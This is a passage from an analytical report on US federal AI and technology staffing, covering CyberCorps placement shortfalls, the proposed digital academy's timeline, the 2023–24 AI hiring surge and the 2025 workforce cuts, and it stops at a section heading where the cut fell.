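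In November 2025, OPM planned a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time to find jobs once that fall's government shutdown ended, and a spokeswoman said that no scholars had been sent into repayment, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue 'mass deferment' of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) noted that OPM gave no exact timeline. An organizer of the scholars said extra time would help little while agencies were not hiring.

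It is unclear whether or when the deferment formally took effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Opens 100 Cyber Roles for Students Through CyberCorps Program* described it as having already given graduates more time, but in April 2026 CyberScoop still called it a plan.

In April 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, canceled the 100 internship roles in MeriTalk's headline. It had invited scholars to apply by February 27 for internships of at least 12 weeks, starting in May. Then its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, went about two months without funding because of a dispute in Congress over immigration enforcement. An exemption from a hiring freeze would not have prevented the cancellation, because the immediate cause this time was the gap in funding. A CISA official apologized to students for "the run-around" they had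 now had two years in a row, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). CISA said it was still hiring graduates of the program for critical posts.

### Placement figures

OPM told CyberScoop in April that it was confident of placing nearly all eligible scholars "within the next couple months" (*CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*). The April 28 slides for OPM's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026) listed more than 700 scholars seeking placement and slightly over 600 still in school. They also gave a placement rate of 92 percent as of August 2025.

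The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the rate covers many years of graduates, and the slides do not explain how OPM calculated it. CyberCorps has awarded more than 6,200 scholarships since 2001. The backlog of 700 is about an eighth of the roughly 5,600 recipients who are not current students. Recent classes are a better comparison. If scholarships last two years on average, 600 students means about 300 graduates a year, so the backlog was probably larger than two full graduating classes. A high rate over two decades is therefore a poor guide to a 2025 graduate's chances.

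In June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) listed 549 people in the CyberCorps talent pool, the latest count available and about 150 fewer than the April figure. Some of those 150 presumably found jobs, although the pool may leave out people whom the April figure included. Either way, OPM was still well short of placing nearly everyone.

The same memo listed another 1,280 technology candidates whom OPM had already assessed, including 911 for the US Tech Force, and urged agencies to hire from these pools before advertising new jobs. In all, 1,829 people had passed some form of vetting and were waiting for an agency to choose them. Any hiring pool contains more people than will get jobs, and new graduates do not compete directly for senior Tech Force posts. Even so, there were enough candidates for entry-level cyber jobs in mid-2026, and hiring was limited by a lack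 of funded posts and of managers ready to fill them.

The government has nevertheless kept adding students. The administration had proposed cutting CyberCorps funding by 65 percent for fiscal 2026, but on July 28, 2026, NSF announced the first awards under an expanded version, CyberAICorps. The new version also covers the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. Two days later, OPM told agencies to identify the technology jobs they meant to fill from the program in their staffing plans. If the new scholars get one to three years of support, the first will need those jobs from about 2027.

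The Pentagon's program is also still running. In July 2026, the chief information officer of what the administration now calls the Department of War announced that 24 of the program's scholars were spending the summer looking for vulnerabilities in AI and satellite systems (DoW CIO, 2026). That figure covers only one summer program, so it doesn't measure total enrollment or how many graduates found permanent jobs.

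CyberCorps may also find it harder to recruit good students. Professors nominate candidates, and a former White House official told Route Fifty that professors might stop if they thought their students would end up in debt. Several participants told CyberScoop that they regretted joining. If strong students stay away for this reason, the program will still suffer after the backlog clears.

### How long an academy would take

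The commission's timetable for the academy varied. In 2020 it expected the first students three years after Congress provided the money, and the first graduates by 2027, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO leads federal tech college initiative*. By March 2021 it expected the first class three to five years after Congress authorized the academy. Robert Work, the vice chair, was more hopeful, saying the academy would take "maybe a year to stand up" and would help the government become AI-ready by 2025. A four-year degree could not have produced graduates by then, since students who entered in 2022 would have graduated in 2026.

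The 2021 schedule gives these dates for a law passed that year and for one passed in 2027:

| Milestone | Years after the law | Law passed in 2021 | Law passed in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First students arrive | 3–5 | 2024–2026 | 2030–2032 |
| First students graduate | 7–9 | 2028–2030 | 2034–2036 |
| First graduates finish a year in post | 8–10 | 2029–2031 | 2035–2037 |
| First graduates finish their service | 12–14 | 2033–2035 | 2039–2041 |

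Even if Congress had acted on the final report immediately, the academy would have no graduates today. On the fastest schedule, its first students would be in their third year, and on the slowest, they would have arrived this fall. If a law passed in 2027, the first graduates would complete a useful year of work around the middle of the 2030s, later than many current forecasts for AGI. That timeline assumes they start work as soon as they graduate. Nine months of onboarding would take up three-quarters of their first year, so the commission's plan to handle clearances and placement during the degree was important.

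Scholarships can produce graduates much sooner than a new academy because they can support students who are close to finishing. The Pentagon had graduates looking for work by May 2025, about two and a half years after the law passed. It had a head start because the program, according to Federal News Network, expanded university cyber education that the department already funded.

All these dates also depend on agencies having vacancies in the right year. If 500 people graduate and agencies have posts for only 100, the first year yields 100 person-years of work instead of 500. The other 400 join the next class in looking for jobs, and agencies need 900 entry-level vacancies to catch up. Under President Trump's one-for-four hiring ratio, agencies without an exception would have needed 2,000 departures to hire 500 graduates, and all 500 hires allowed by those departures would have had to come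 from the academy.

An academy also has to set its class size four years before it knows how many jobs there will be. Students who started a four-year degree in the fall of 2021, when one member of GAO's panel reported more than 2,000 open positions at a single agency, graduated in the spring of 2025, during the hiring freeze. Military academies face this problem less because the services that train officers also control their posts. The independent agency running the digital academy could not have created jobs in other departments.

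As a remedy, CyberCorps students suggested to CyberScoop that scholarships be offered only if a job exists for the recipient. The Pentagon's separate SMART scholarship, for science and engineering students, comes close to this. Huston (2026), in *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships*, reported that seven students at the University of Central Florida had civilian defense jobs lined up along with their tuition. A hiring freeze can still block a planned job, but an office that has committed to a particular student has more reason to defend the position. For a four-year academy, agencies would have to commit before the student's first class and keep the position funded through four annual budgets.

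## The AI hiring surge of 2023 and 2024

Academies and scholarships take years to produce engineers. On October 30, 2023, President Biden tried a quicker approach by recruiting people who already had the skills. Section 10.2 of Executive Order 14110, his order on the safe development and use of AI, called for "a national surge in AI talent" in the federal government. A year later, the White House reported more than 250 hires. The order provided no money for their salaries, and its final section made everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations" (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order also cannot raise a pay cap set by Congress.

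### What the order required

The White House science and budget offices had 45 days to identify the work that most needed AI staff. The deputy chief of staff for policy had the same deadline to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force to speed up and track hiring. OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed direct hire authority for AI jobs, 90 days to organize a shared hiring action and 120 days to issue guidance on existing pay incentives. It only had to "assess mechanisms" for speeding up background checks, with no deadline, although much of the delay in hiring comes after a candidate has accepted.

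The task force first met on November 17 and then weekly until February. The administration had already opened a single website for applicants, ai.gov/apply, which sent them to several recruiting programs. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) cites officials as saying that the site had directed about 2,300 applications to four of these programs by February 2024.

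On December 29, OPM gave all agencies direct hire authority for AI work in four occupations: IT specialist, computer scientist, computer engineer, and management and program analyst. The authority covers grades GS-9 to GS-15 and runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. OPM also allowed temporary excepted appointments of up to four years for people carrying out the order.

In pooled hiring, several agencies share one list of qualified candidates. For a data scientist pool in January 2024, ten specialists from nine agencies identified the skills the job required, and OPM posted the announcement. Candidates who agreed to share their applications could then get offers from agencies they had never applied to.

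Three existing programs also recruited more AI staff. The US Digital Service, a White House team of more than 200, hired senior technologists to improve public-facing services. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program had senior technologists advise an agency for a year. The US Digital Corps hired people early in their careers for two-year fellowships that ended in a permanent federal job.

### Applications and hires

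In the month after the order, AI applications to these programs rose by an average of 288 percent, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The Fellows and the Digital Corps together received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in two weeks.

In April 2024 the task force gave the President these figures, which leave out the Defense Department:

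| Route | Change in AI applicants | Hired, Oct. 30, 2023–Mar. 31, 2024 | Planned, Apr.–Aug. 2024 | Planned, Sept. 2024–Sept. 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Digital Service | +2,325% | 1 | 7 | To be decided |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | +604% | 21 | 13 | To be decided |
| US Digital Corps | +176% | 0 | 52 | To be decided |
| Agencies' own hiring | About +200% | 150+ | None listed | 500+ |
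| Total | About +288% | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

Agencies hired most of the early recruits themselves, and the three programs accounted for only 22 of them. In late July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) put total hires at more than 200. By October 30 the total was more than 250, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

Agencies and programs slowed their hiring from about 34 people a month in the first five months to about 11 a month in the next seven. The official totals are all minimums, so these rates are approximate, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Hiring probably slowed partly because many of the early recruits were already being hired when Biden signed the order. The average federal hire took 101 days, and direct hire authority had existed for only three months by the end of March.

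It is also unclear how many of the 250 the government would have hired without a surge. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, reports in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that federal agencies asked for AI skills in 184 job listings in 2021 and 318 in 2024. At the 2021 rate, agencies would still have posted more than half of the 2024 listings. The order was not the only reason for the increase, since ChatGPT also came out between those two years.

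### A target of 500 or 750

The task force's table lists 172 people already hired, 72 hires planned for spring and summer, and then 500 more, for a total of 744. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) evidently rounded that total to get its figure of 750 projected hires. News reports differed on the target. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024) correctly reported that the 500 were additional hires. In April 2024, Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* gave the goal as at least 500 hires by the end of fiscal 2025. Three months later, its *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* put the administration "nearly halfway" there, although the 500 did not include people already hired.

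Agencies had hired 200 people by July, a little over a quarter of the total of 744, and 250 by October, about a third. To reach the total by the end of September 2025, they would have had to hire about 45 people a month, four times their pace since April. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order and froze civilian hiring.

The Defense Department had its own, much larger plans, for more than 2,500 AI and AI-enabling hires by fiscal 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal 2025. These numbers deserve little weight because the department could not reliably say who counted toward them. GAO found in December 2023 that the department had not finished defining its AI workforce and had no timeline for doing so, and both were still true in August 2024.

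### Whether 250 was a lot

Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at Accenture Federal Services, called the first 200 hires "quite impressive" in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. She pointed out that technology companies, drug companies and universities were competing for the same people. Pat Tamburrino, a former Pentagon personnel chief, thought the number mattered less than the new hiring arrangements, which agencies could keep using. Both had some interest in judging the hiring a success, since Zheng's company helps agencies adopt AI and Tamburrino's foundation connects outside experts with government. Still, the administration recruited these people without new money or higher pay scales.

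The surge's 250 recruits amounted to one for every 400 positions in the government's main IT job series, which has about 100,000. They made up only about one in 8,800 of the whole federal workforce, which OPM (2024) put at 2.2 million, but that comparison is too harsh because most federal employees do work that has little to do with building or overseeing AI.

The fairest way to judge the surge is against agencies' own estimates of their needs. In April 2024 they told the task force that they needed more than 350 people beyond the 500 they planned to hire. Adding the 250 people hired by October gives a total need of about 1,100. The surge met less than a quarter of that need in its first year, a respectable result for a recruiting campaign with no budget for salaries.

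### Who counted as AI talent

All these totals cover "AI and AI-enabling" roles. The budget office defined the term to include anyone whose major duties are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". The task force's list of such roles included data scientists and software engineers, but also economists, sociologists, product and program managers, privacy and civil rights lawyers, and technical recruiters.

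Such a broad category makes sense because an engineer can do very little until someone has organized the data and obtained permission to use it.

But descriptions of the recruits soon left out this qualification. By October 2024 the White House was calling all 250 "AI practitioners", and news reports called them "AI experts". Readers could easily have concluded that the government had hired 250 people who understood the most advanced models.

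The published totals do not show how many recruits could evaluate a frontier model, one of the most capable models available. An evaluator has to design tests of whether the model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack, then run them and judge whether the results are reliable. The closest thing to a breakdown covers the 114 people whom the Fellows and the Digital Corps expected to hire in 2024. Of these, 35 were AI-specific, 51 were AI-enabling and 28 were neither. Government Executive combined the first two groups and reported that about 75 percent worked on AI, but the AI-specific fellows alone made up 31 percent.

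If the 250 recruits were split between AI-specific and AI-enabling jobs in the same proportion as the fellows, about 100 of them had AI-specific jobs. Far fewer were evaluators, judging by the work the administration described. Recruits advised on AI investments, wrote policy for the government's own use of AI and looked for ways to speed up permitting. The Department of Homeland Security hired more than 30 people for a new AI Corps. Some of them studied how AI could forecast the effects of supply chain disruptions, and others studied how it could help investigators combat fentanyl and human trafficking. Testing frontier models was mainly the job of the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. A few dozen is a generous guess at how many surge recruits could have done that work.

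### GAO's perfect score

In September 2024 GAO reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the order's requirements that it reviewed, seven on talent and six on managing AI. GAO chose these from more than 100 requirements because they were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Its auditors compared each requirement with the agencies' documents and interviewed officials.

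This was a check on whether agencies had completed their assigned tasks, some of which were easy. OPM had to "consider" allowing excepted appointments. The recruiting programs had to write plans and start carrying them out. The board of a technology fund had to consider giving AI projects priority, and the board passed because its members had discussed the idea at two meetings. The General Services Administration also passed, although it published a framework for approving new AI tools on June 27, months after the January deadline.

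None of the 13 requirements set a number of hires or a level of skill. OPM could have issued every memo on time and received the same score even if no agency had hired anyone. The result still matters, because agencies often fail to finish even this kind of paperwork. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about earlier AI requirements, and by August 2024 the agencies had acted on four.

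Measuring capability would require checking whether agencies could now build, buy or test AI systems that they could not handle before. The task force came closer to this with a survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies. More than half said their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or procure AI. About half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit it, and a similar share said there was no clear process for requesting these resources. The sample was small, and the task force published the results in April 2024, before most recruits could have made much difference. Repeating the survey a year later would have tested the surge better than GAO's checklist did.

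### What still stood in the way

Jennifer Anastasoff, who helped found the US Digital Service, told Government Executive that many technologists wanted to work in government but did not know how to get through its hiring process. A lack of applicants was not the main problem, as the Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with AI or AI-enabling expertise. It hired 23 technologists and expected eight more AI and AI-enabling experts by May 2024.

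Applications multiplied even though federal pay scales did not change, which supports the NSCAI's view that salary is not the biggest obstacle to recruiting. However, layoffs at technology companies in 2023 had made federal jobs more attractive, and a large applicant pool may not include the rarest specialists. David Mathison, who founded a conference for chief AI officers, told Federal News Network that agencies were "priced out of the market" at the $600,000 to $1.2 million that people in that role earned at American technology and financial companies.

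The surge mainly removed legal obstacles to hiring, but agencies made limited use of their new freedom. Only about 30 percent of AI and AI-enabling job announcements used direct hire authority in the months after the order. Brookings found that 33 percent of AI listings used some faster hiring route, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings.

Hiring probably sped up only modestly, since skipping the ranking of candidates saves about two weeks. The task force reported how many people agencies had hired, but not how long hiring took.

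The task force told Biden that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles. In February 2024 OPM reminded agencies of the incentives they could already offer, such as retention bonuses and student loan repayment. OPM needed Congress to raise the limits on several of these, and sent it a proposal to do so.

The most important remaining constraint was probably money for positions. Agencies wanted 350 more people than they planned to hire, even though applications for these roles had doubled. The task force's first recommendation was that Congress fund AI staff. The President's budget for fiscal 2025 requested $70 million for agencies to promote responsible AI and establish chief AI officers, $20 million for AI and technology staff at the Digital Service, and $8 million for AI hires on digital teams at eleven agencies.

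The surge also did little to make the new jobs last. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for authorizing direct hire but criticized its delays in carrying out the AI in Government Act of 2020. In comments that Stanford Law School republished, he warned that the talent surge could become a "talent blip" without a forecast of staffing needs and an occupational series for AI. Many of the recruits had fixed terms, and many were still on probation in February 2025, when agencies began dismissing probationary staff.

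## The workforce cuts of 2025

Those dismissals were part of a much larger reduction. Between January 20 and December 31, 2025, 352,285 people left federal jobs, and 19,519 of them worked in technology, data or telecommunications, according to OPM data reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The administration froze hiring, paid employees to resign, dismissed recent hires and carried out formal layoffs, which accounted for only about 450 of the technology departures. Much of the pressure to cut staff came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led for its first four months.

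### How the cuts worked

The hiring freeze of January 20 made it hard to replace employees who left, though the freeze itself removed nobody. The White House's *Hiring Freeze* (2025) barred agencies from filling jobs outside the exempt fields, even jobs that were already vacant at noon that day. Case-by-case approval began in October, but the June edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) still described the freeze as extended indefinitely.

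On January 28, OPM emailed federal employees an offer called deferred resignation. Anyone who replied with the word "Resign" would keep full pay and benefits until September 30 without having to return to the office. OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025) also said that most agencies were likely to shrink, and that OPM could not give employees who stayed "full assurance regarding the certainty of your position or agency". Some departments later made their own offers.

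Agencies put most employees who accepted deferred resignation on paid leave. By the end of June 2025 they had approved 143,904 deferred resignations, but only 593 of those employees had left the payroll, according to the February edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Mid-2025 headcounts therefore leave out much of the loss, because they include people who had already stopped working.

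The dismissal of recent hires began when OPM gave agencies four days from January 20 to list everyone on probation and told them to decide promptly whom to keep (Ezell, 2025, *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details*). On February 14, OPM told agencies by email to begin mass dismissals and supplied template letters citing poor performance. Gilbert Employment Law (2025), a firm that represents federal employees, wrote that there was no sign that OPM or the agencies had reviewed anyone's performance.

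A federal court ordered OPM to stop directing the dismissals, and in March OPM revised its memo to say that the decisions belonged to the agencies. Two courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed employees, but higher courts put both orders on hold. In September 2025 a court in California ruled that OPM had never had the authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their staff. The government's appeal was still pending in June 2026.

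A formal layoff, which the government calls a reduction in force, is slower. The agency groups interchangeable jobs, ranks the people in them, and normally gives the lowest-ranked 60 days' notice. President Trump ordered agencies to prepare large layoffs on February 11. Courts blocked the layoffs for part of the year. In November, Congress canceled the notices agencies had issued since October 1 and generally barred new ones until January 30, 2026.

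GAO's figures for all staff cover 22 large agencies. The technology figures come from OPM data that MeriTalk reported for a slightly narrower group than Nextgov/FCW's, namely IT management and telecommunications:

| How people left in 2025 | All staff | IT and telecommunications staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 8,910 |
| Dismissal during probation or trial period | 6,697 | Included in "other routes" |
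| Formal layoff | 6,331 | 435 |
| Other routes, including ordinary resignation, retirement and expired appointments | 236,105 | 7,729 |
| Total | 377,722 | 17,074 |

### Why the newest engineers were the easiest to remove

A machine-learning engineer hired through direct hire in mid-2024 would still have been on probation in February 2025, so her agency could have dismissed her without comparing her with anyone. In a formal layoff, most agencies ranked employees by type of appointment, then veterans' preference, then length of service, according to OPM's *Reduction in Force (RIF) Basics* (2025). Good performance ratings counted only as extra years of service. The engineer would therefore have ranked below every colleague in the same kind of job who had full career status, even if she was the only one who could test a model.

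Engineers on term appointments ranked lower still. Those on short temporary appointments did not compete to keep their jobs, and Lawfare noted that the February 11 order told agencies to dismiss temporary employees wherever layoffs were likely. Many of the surge's hires therefore had little protection under these rules.

OPM has since changed the ranking. For layoff notices issued from September 2, 2026, performance comes first, and employees in an initial probationary or trial period are no longer ranked against others, according to Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*. A manager can now keep a new engineer while laying off a long-serving colleague, which the old rules made difficult, but can also let the engineer go without any ranking if she is still in that initial period.

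Most new hires stayed, even though they were easy to remove. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) found that 19 percent of probationary employees at 11 agencies with health or safety missions left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees. Of the probationary employees who left, nearly four-fifths resigned, retired or took deferred resignation. Ordinary turnover probably explains some of the gap, since many new hires quit in any year. The gap varied by agency. At the Energy Department, 34 percent of probationary staff left, compared with 19 percent of all staff, while at the Defense Department both figures were about 14 percent. GAO's sample left out the General Services Administration, where some of the government's central technology teams worked. The sample's probationary employees included people who had just become managers as well as new hires.

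### What happened to the surge recruits

In April 2025, Bennett's Time magazine article *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* cited several former officials as saying that most of the 200 or more AI specialists hired in the surge were already gone. The only number came from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 people and estimated that about 10 percent of them remained. The White House and the budget office did not respond to Time's questions.

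Quirarte knew the recruits well, but she resigned 23 days into the new administration, shortly before OPM's email of February 14. Her estimate must therefore rely largely on what others told her afterwards. It also differs greatly from GAO's finding that about four in five probationary employees stayed through all of 2025, though the recruits were concentrated in teams more exposed to the cuts.

Another reason for caution is that most of the hiring took place before April 2024. Anyone who entered the competitive service before mid-February 2024 had finished probation by the time the mass dismissals began. Most recruits in the excepted service were still in their trial period, which is longer.

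There is better evidence that the surge's recruiting programs were badly damaged. DOGE took over the US Digital Service. FedScoop cited a WIRED report that Presidential Innovation Fellows were among the people dismissed in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) wrote that DOGE had gutted the US Digital Corps. It is reasonable to believe that a large share of the recruits left, quite possibly most of them, but the 10 percent figure is one well-informed person's guess.

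Official data cannot easily settle the matter, because OPM publishes departures by occupational series and the surge recruits were spread across many series. A count of departing computer scientists would leave out recruits who were lawyers or economists.

### The US Digital Service and 18F

On his first day in office, President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The next day, staff had to attend interviews with people wearing White House visitors' badges, some of whom would not give their names. According to a resignation letter quoted in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025), the interviewers asked about political loyalty and showed "limited technical ability".

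In February DOGE laid off about 40 of the office's staff. Only one was an engineer, and he believed he had lost his job for endorsing Kamala Harris and criticizing Musk. The others were mostly designers, product managers, and human resources and contracting staff. Current and former employees told the Associated Press that Musk had tried to keep the technical people. But 21 of the roughly 65 remaining staff, including engineers and data scientists, resigned together on February 25. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services.

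The 21 resignations are an extreme case, but they fit the NSCAI's argument that technologists leave government over the work more than the pay. All 21 people had held senior jobs at technology companies and had presumably accepted lower salaries to join the government, and they quit when the work changed.

The General Services Administration closed its digital consultancy, 18F, at the end of the same week. The office helped other agencies buy and build software, and completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and other federal bodies in its first ten years. Thomas Shedd, the official in charge, told its staff of about 85 in an email that their work was "non-critical", according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). He cited the President's workforce order and an instruction to cut nonessential consulting.

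Some of the criticism of 18F was justified. Early audits found that it broke federal rules and cost more than it collected in fees from agencies. In 2023 an inspector general found that it had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. But 18F had since regained some of its customers' trust, and it had worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Direct File, a free tax-filing service available in 25 states by the time 18F closed. The official explanation for the closure concerned whether 18F was essential, not the old audits. About a month before the closure, Musk had posted that 18F had been "deleted".

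Eighty former employees appealed in May 2025, arguing that the administration had not followed the layoff rules (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE, former staff claim*).

### How many technology staff left

The government lost 17,074 IT and telecommunications staff, equal to roughly one-sixth of the 100,000 or so positions in the main IT series. That is close to the rate for the whole workforce, so the cuts do not seem to have fallen much harder on technology staff than on other employees.

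Agencies replaced few of the technology staff who left. Nextgov/FCW put the net loss at 17,228, which means that agencies hired about 2,300 people into these jobs while 19,519 left, or one hire for every eight or nine departures. Across the 22 agencies in GAO's count, the ratio was about one for every three, partly because some fields were exempt from the freeze. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, hired almost as many people as it lost.

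The Defense Department had the most deferred resignations among IT and telecommunications staff (3,357), followed by the Treasury (1,462). The Department of Health and Human Services laid off the most such workers (150), after an April restructuring that centralized its IT staff. At the IRS, part of the Treasury, 2,000 technology employees had left by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump’s OPM director wants to attract tech talent* (2025).

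CISA, the cybersecurity agency, had much heavier losses, shedding nearly 40 percent of its workforce in 2025, according to *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its parent department shrank by less than 1 percent, so the department's total does not reflect the losses at CISA. But the CISA figure covers all employees and does not show how many were technical.

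OPM's data leave out contractors and the intelligence agencies (Partnership for Public Service, *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, 2026). An agency that replaced an employee with a contractor would show a loss in these figures even if the same work continued.

### Whether people left voluntarily

The administration first justified the cuts by the size and cost of the workforce. A White House fact sheet of February 2025 said there were "too many federal employees" and put the cost of paying civilian staff at nearly $300 billion in fiscal 2022, excluding pensions. In its January email, OPM also promised higher performance standards. Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the reductions save about $41 billion a year, or just over 2 percent of the federal deficit, according to Columbia Gorge News.

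Technology staff made up about 7 percent of the net reduction. If they cost the same as the average employee, their share of Edwards's savings would be nearly $3 billion a year. Any payments agencies now make to contractors for the same work would reduce those savings, as would the cost of fixing systems that nobody maintained. The deferred resignation program also cost money because the government paid participants for up to eight months, or longer for some who were retiring, while most of them were on leave.

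The performance argument is much weaker. The February dismissals used a standard letter, and the layoff rules ranked performance last among their criteria. More than half of the IT and telecommunications staff who left took an offer that was open to staff regardless of performance. People with good prospects elsewhere had the most reason to accept it.

The administration's other defense is that most people chose to leave. In December 2025, Kupor, OPM's director, said that about 317,000 people would leave that year and that only 24,000 departures were involuntary. Transport Topics (2025) quoted him as saying that the "mass firing" headlines were incomplete. His count included 17,000 layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025), while GAO counted 6,331. GAO's figure leaves out the Small Business Administration and the Agency for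 International Development, which shrank from 4,895 people to 258, and this probably explains part of the difference.

Critics reply that the choice was not free. On the day of the January email, NTEU (2025), a federal employees' union, told its members that OPM had designed the offer "to entice or scare you into resigning". Many former employees told Nextgov/FCW that they had left because of toxic workplaces or because they faced a layoff if they refused. The January email partly supports the critics, since in it OPM both offered eight months' pay and warned of layoffs. OPM also had people who accepted declare that their decision was "fully voluntary".

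Both descriptions fit some of the people who left. The official codes record a deferred resignation whether an engineer close to retirement welcomed the offer or a colleague on probation took it because she expected to lose her job anyway. The codes also don't show how many people would have left in a normal year, although Kupor classed 129,000 of the 317,000 departures as routine attrition. The cuts therefore account for more than the 450 technology layoffs but fewer than all 19,519 technology departures. The 8,910 deferred resignations are a better starting point, though some of those people would have retired anyway.

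### Recruiting AI staff during the cuts

On April 3, 2025, while the freeze was in force and courts were still hearing cases about the February dismissals, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people who had designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. Time pointed out that agencies were now looking for the experience they had just let go. Agencies had dismissed recent hires in bulk, with no apparent attempt to identify those with the skills in Vought's memo, so the dismissals do not appear to have been a deliberate rejection of the AI specialists the previous administration had hired.

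Agencies were also slow to act on the instruction, judging by the roughly 2,300 technology hires in all of 2025. Serious rehiring began around the end of the year with the launch of the US Tech Force. By February 2026, all six departments and agencies that had lost the most IT management staff were advertising IT jobs. Federal job postings rose 23 percent from February to March, according to Bloomberg Government's *A Year After DOGE, Trump Administration Is Quietly Hiring Again* (2026). A new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows arrived in April.

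Kupor told the Washington Post that the government probably had "some skills that we now need to hire back", but he denied that the turmoil of 2025 had hurt recruiting. The Tech Force had received 6,000 applications by early February 2026. It mainly recruits people early in their careers, however, so it is less clear whether experienced specialists will come back. Meanwhile, the share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 percent, according to Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service.

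### Effects on services, security and AI adoption

The clearest evidence of the cuts' effects concerns delayed projects. Nextgov/FCW reported that the loss of technology staff had stalled the overhaul of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernization of important tax systems. The Social Security Administration moved IT employees, among others, to answering telephones. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* (2026) lists many other disruptions, from hurricane repairs to the removal of lead from schools, but attributes them to staff losses in general rather than to the loss of technology staff in particular.

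OPM's technology office lost an estimated 200 people. The agency's watchdog warned that the losses and the hiring freeze had put a health insurance program for postal workers at risk of failure. By March 2026, OPM's total staff had fallen by 35 percent, and 57 percent of the people who left had at least 11 years of service. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the agency's institutional knowledge and operational capacity, MeriTalk reported. Because other agencies depend on OPM to recruit, the cuts could slow their technical hiring too.

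The loss of staff at CISA is well established, but its effect on security is unclear. A former official told the Washington Post that the agency's ability to detect threats from China, Russia and Iran was "severely diminished". This is an anonymous expert's judgment, and the official did not point to an attack that CISA had missed. The staff who resigned from the DOGE Service also predicted that Americans' data would be less safe. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in January 2026 that the government had not seen "major system disruptions across the board". His statement is some evidence against the direst predictions, but weak network defenses can go unnoticed for a long time.

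The evidence on AI adoption is weaker still. Brookings argued in January 2026 that DOGE "may have" made it harder for agencies to use AI. DOGE had removed people who were working on adoption, and because it presented AI as a way to cut jobs, employees had reason to quietly block pilot projects or wait for short-term technologists to leave. The argument is plausible and draws on job listings and interviews with federal technologists. But Brookings did not compare agencies' use of AI before and after the cuts, or compare agencies that lost many technologists with those that lost few.

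### Why the cuts are a poor test

The US government lost about a sixth of its IT staff in a year. At first sight, this looks like a test of whether technical staff matter, because if they do, the government's systems should have got worse.

The effect of losing engineers is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. All 22 agencies in GAO's count shrank, 18 of them by more than 10 percent, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. An agency that lost its engineers usually also lost managers, contracting officers and the people who knew what the software was for. If its new tax system then arrived late, any of these losses could be the reason. The 2025 government shutdown also interrupted work, and AI coding tools improved so much over the same period that a smaller team might have written as much software as before.

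The people who left were also not a random sample of the workforce. If one office of ten engineers loses the two who were about to retire, and another loses the two who best understand its systems, OPM's data will show a 20 percent cut at both. The second office will have much more trouble maintaining its systems.

Timing also makes the damage harder to measure. Many employees who took deferred resignation stopped working months before they left the payroll, so measuring from the departure dates in the data starts too late. Old systems can also run for years without the people who built them, until something breaks or a law changes. Barbaccia said it "remains to be seen" whether losing so many technology employees was a mistake.

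A fairer test would follow similar projects within one agency for several years, comparing those that kept their technical staff with those that did not. It would be most useful if it separated AI specialists from the much larger number of people who run networks and maintain databases, because most of the people who left in 2025 were in the second group. The Defense Department, which lost more employees than any other, could supply some of the evidence. GAO has recommended that the department develop a plan for sharing lessons from its workforce reductions since January 2025, and the department has agreed.

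## The US Tech Force and staff exchanges with technology companies

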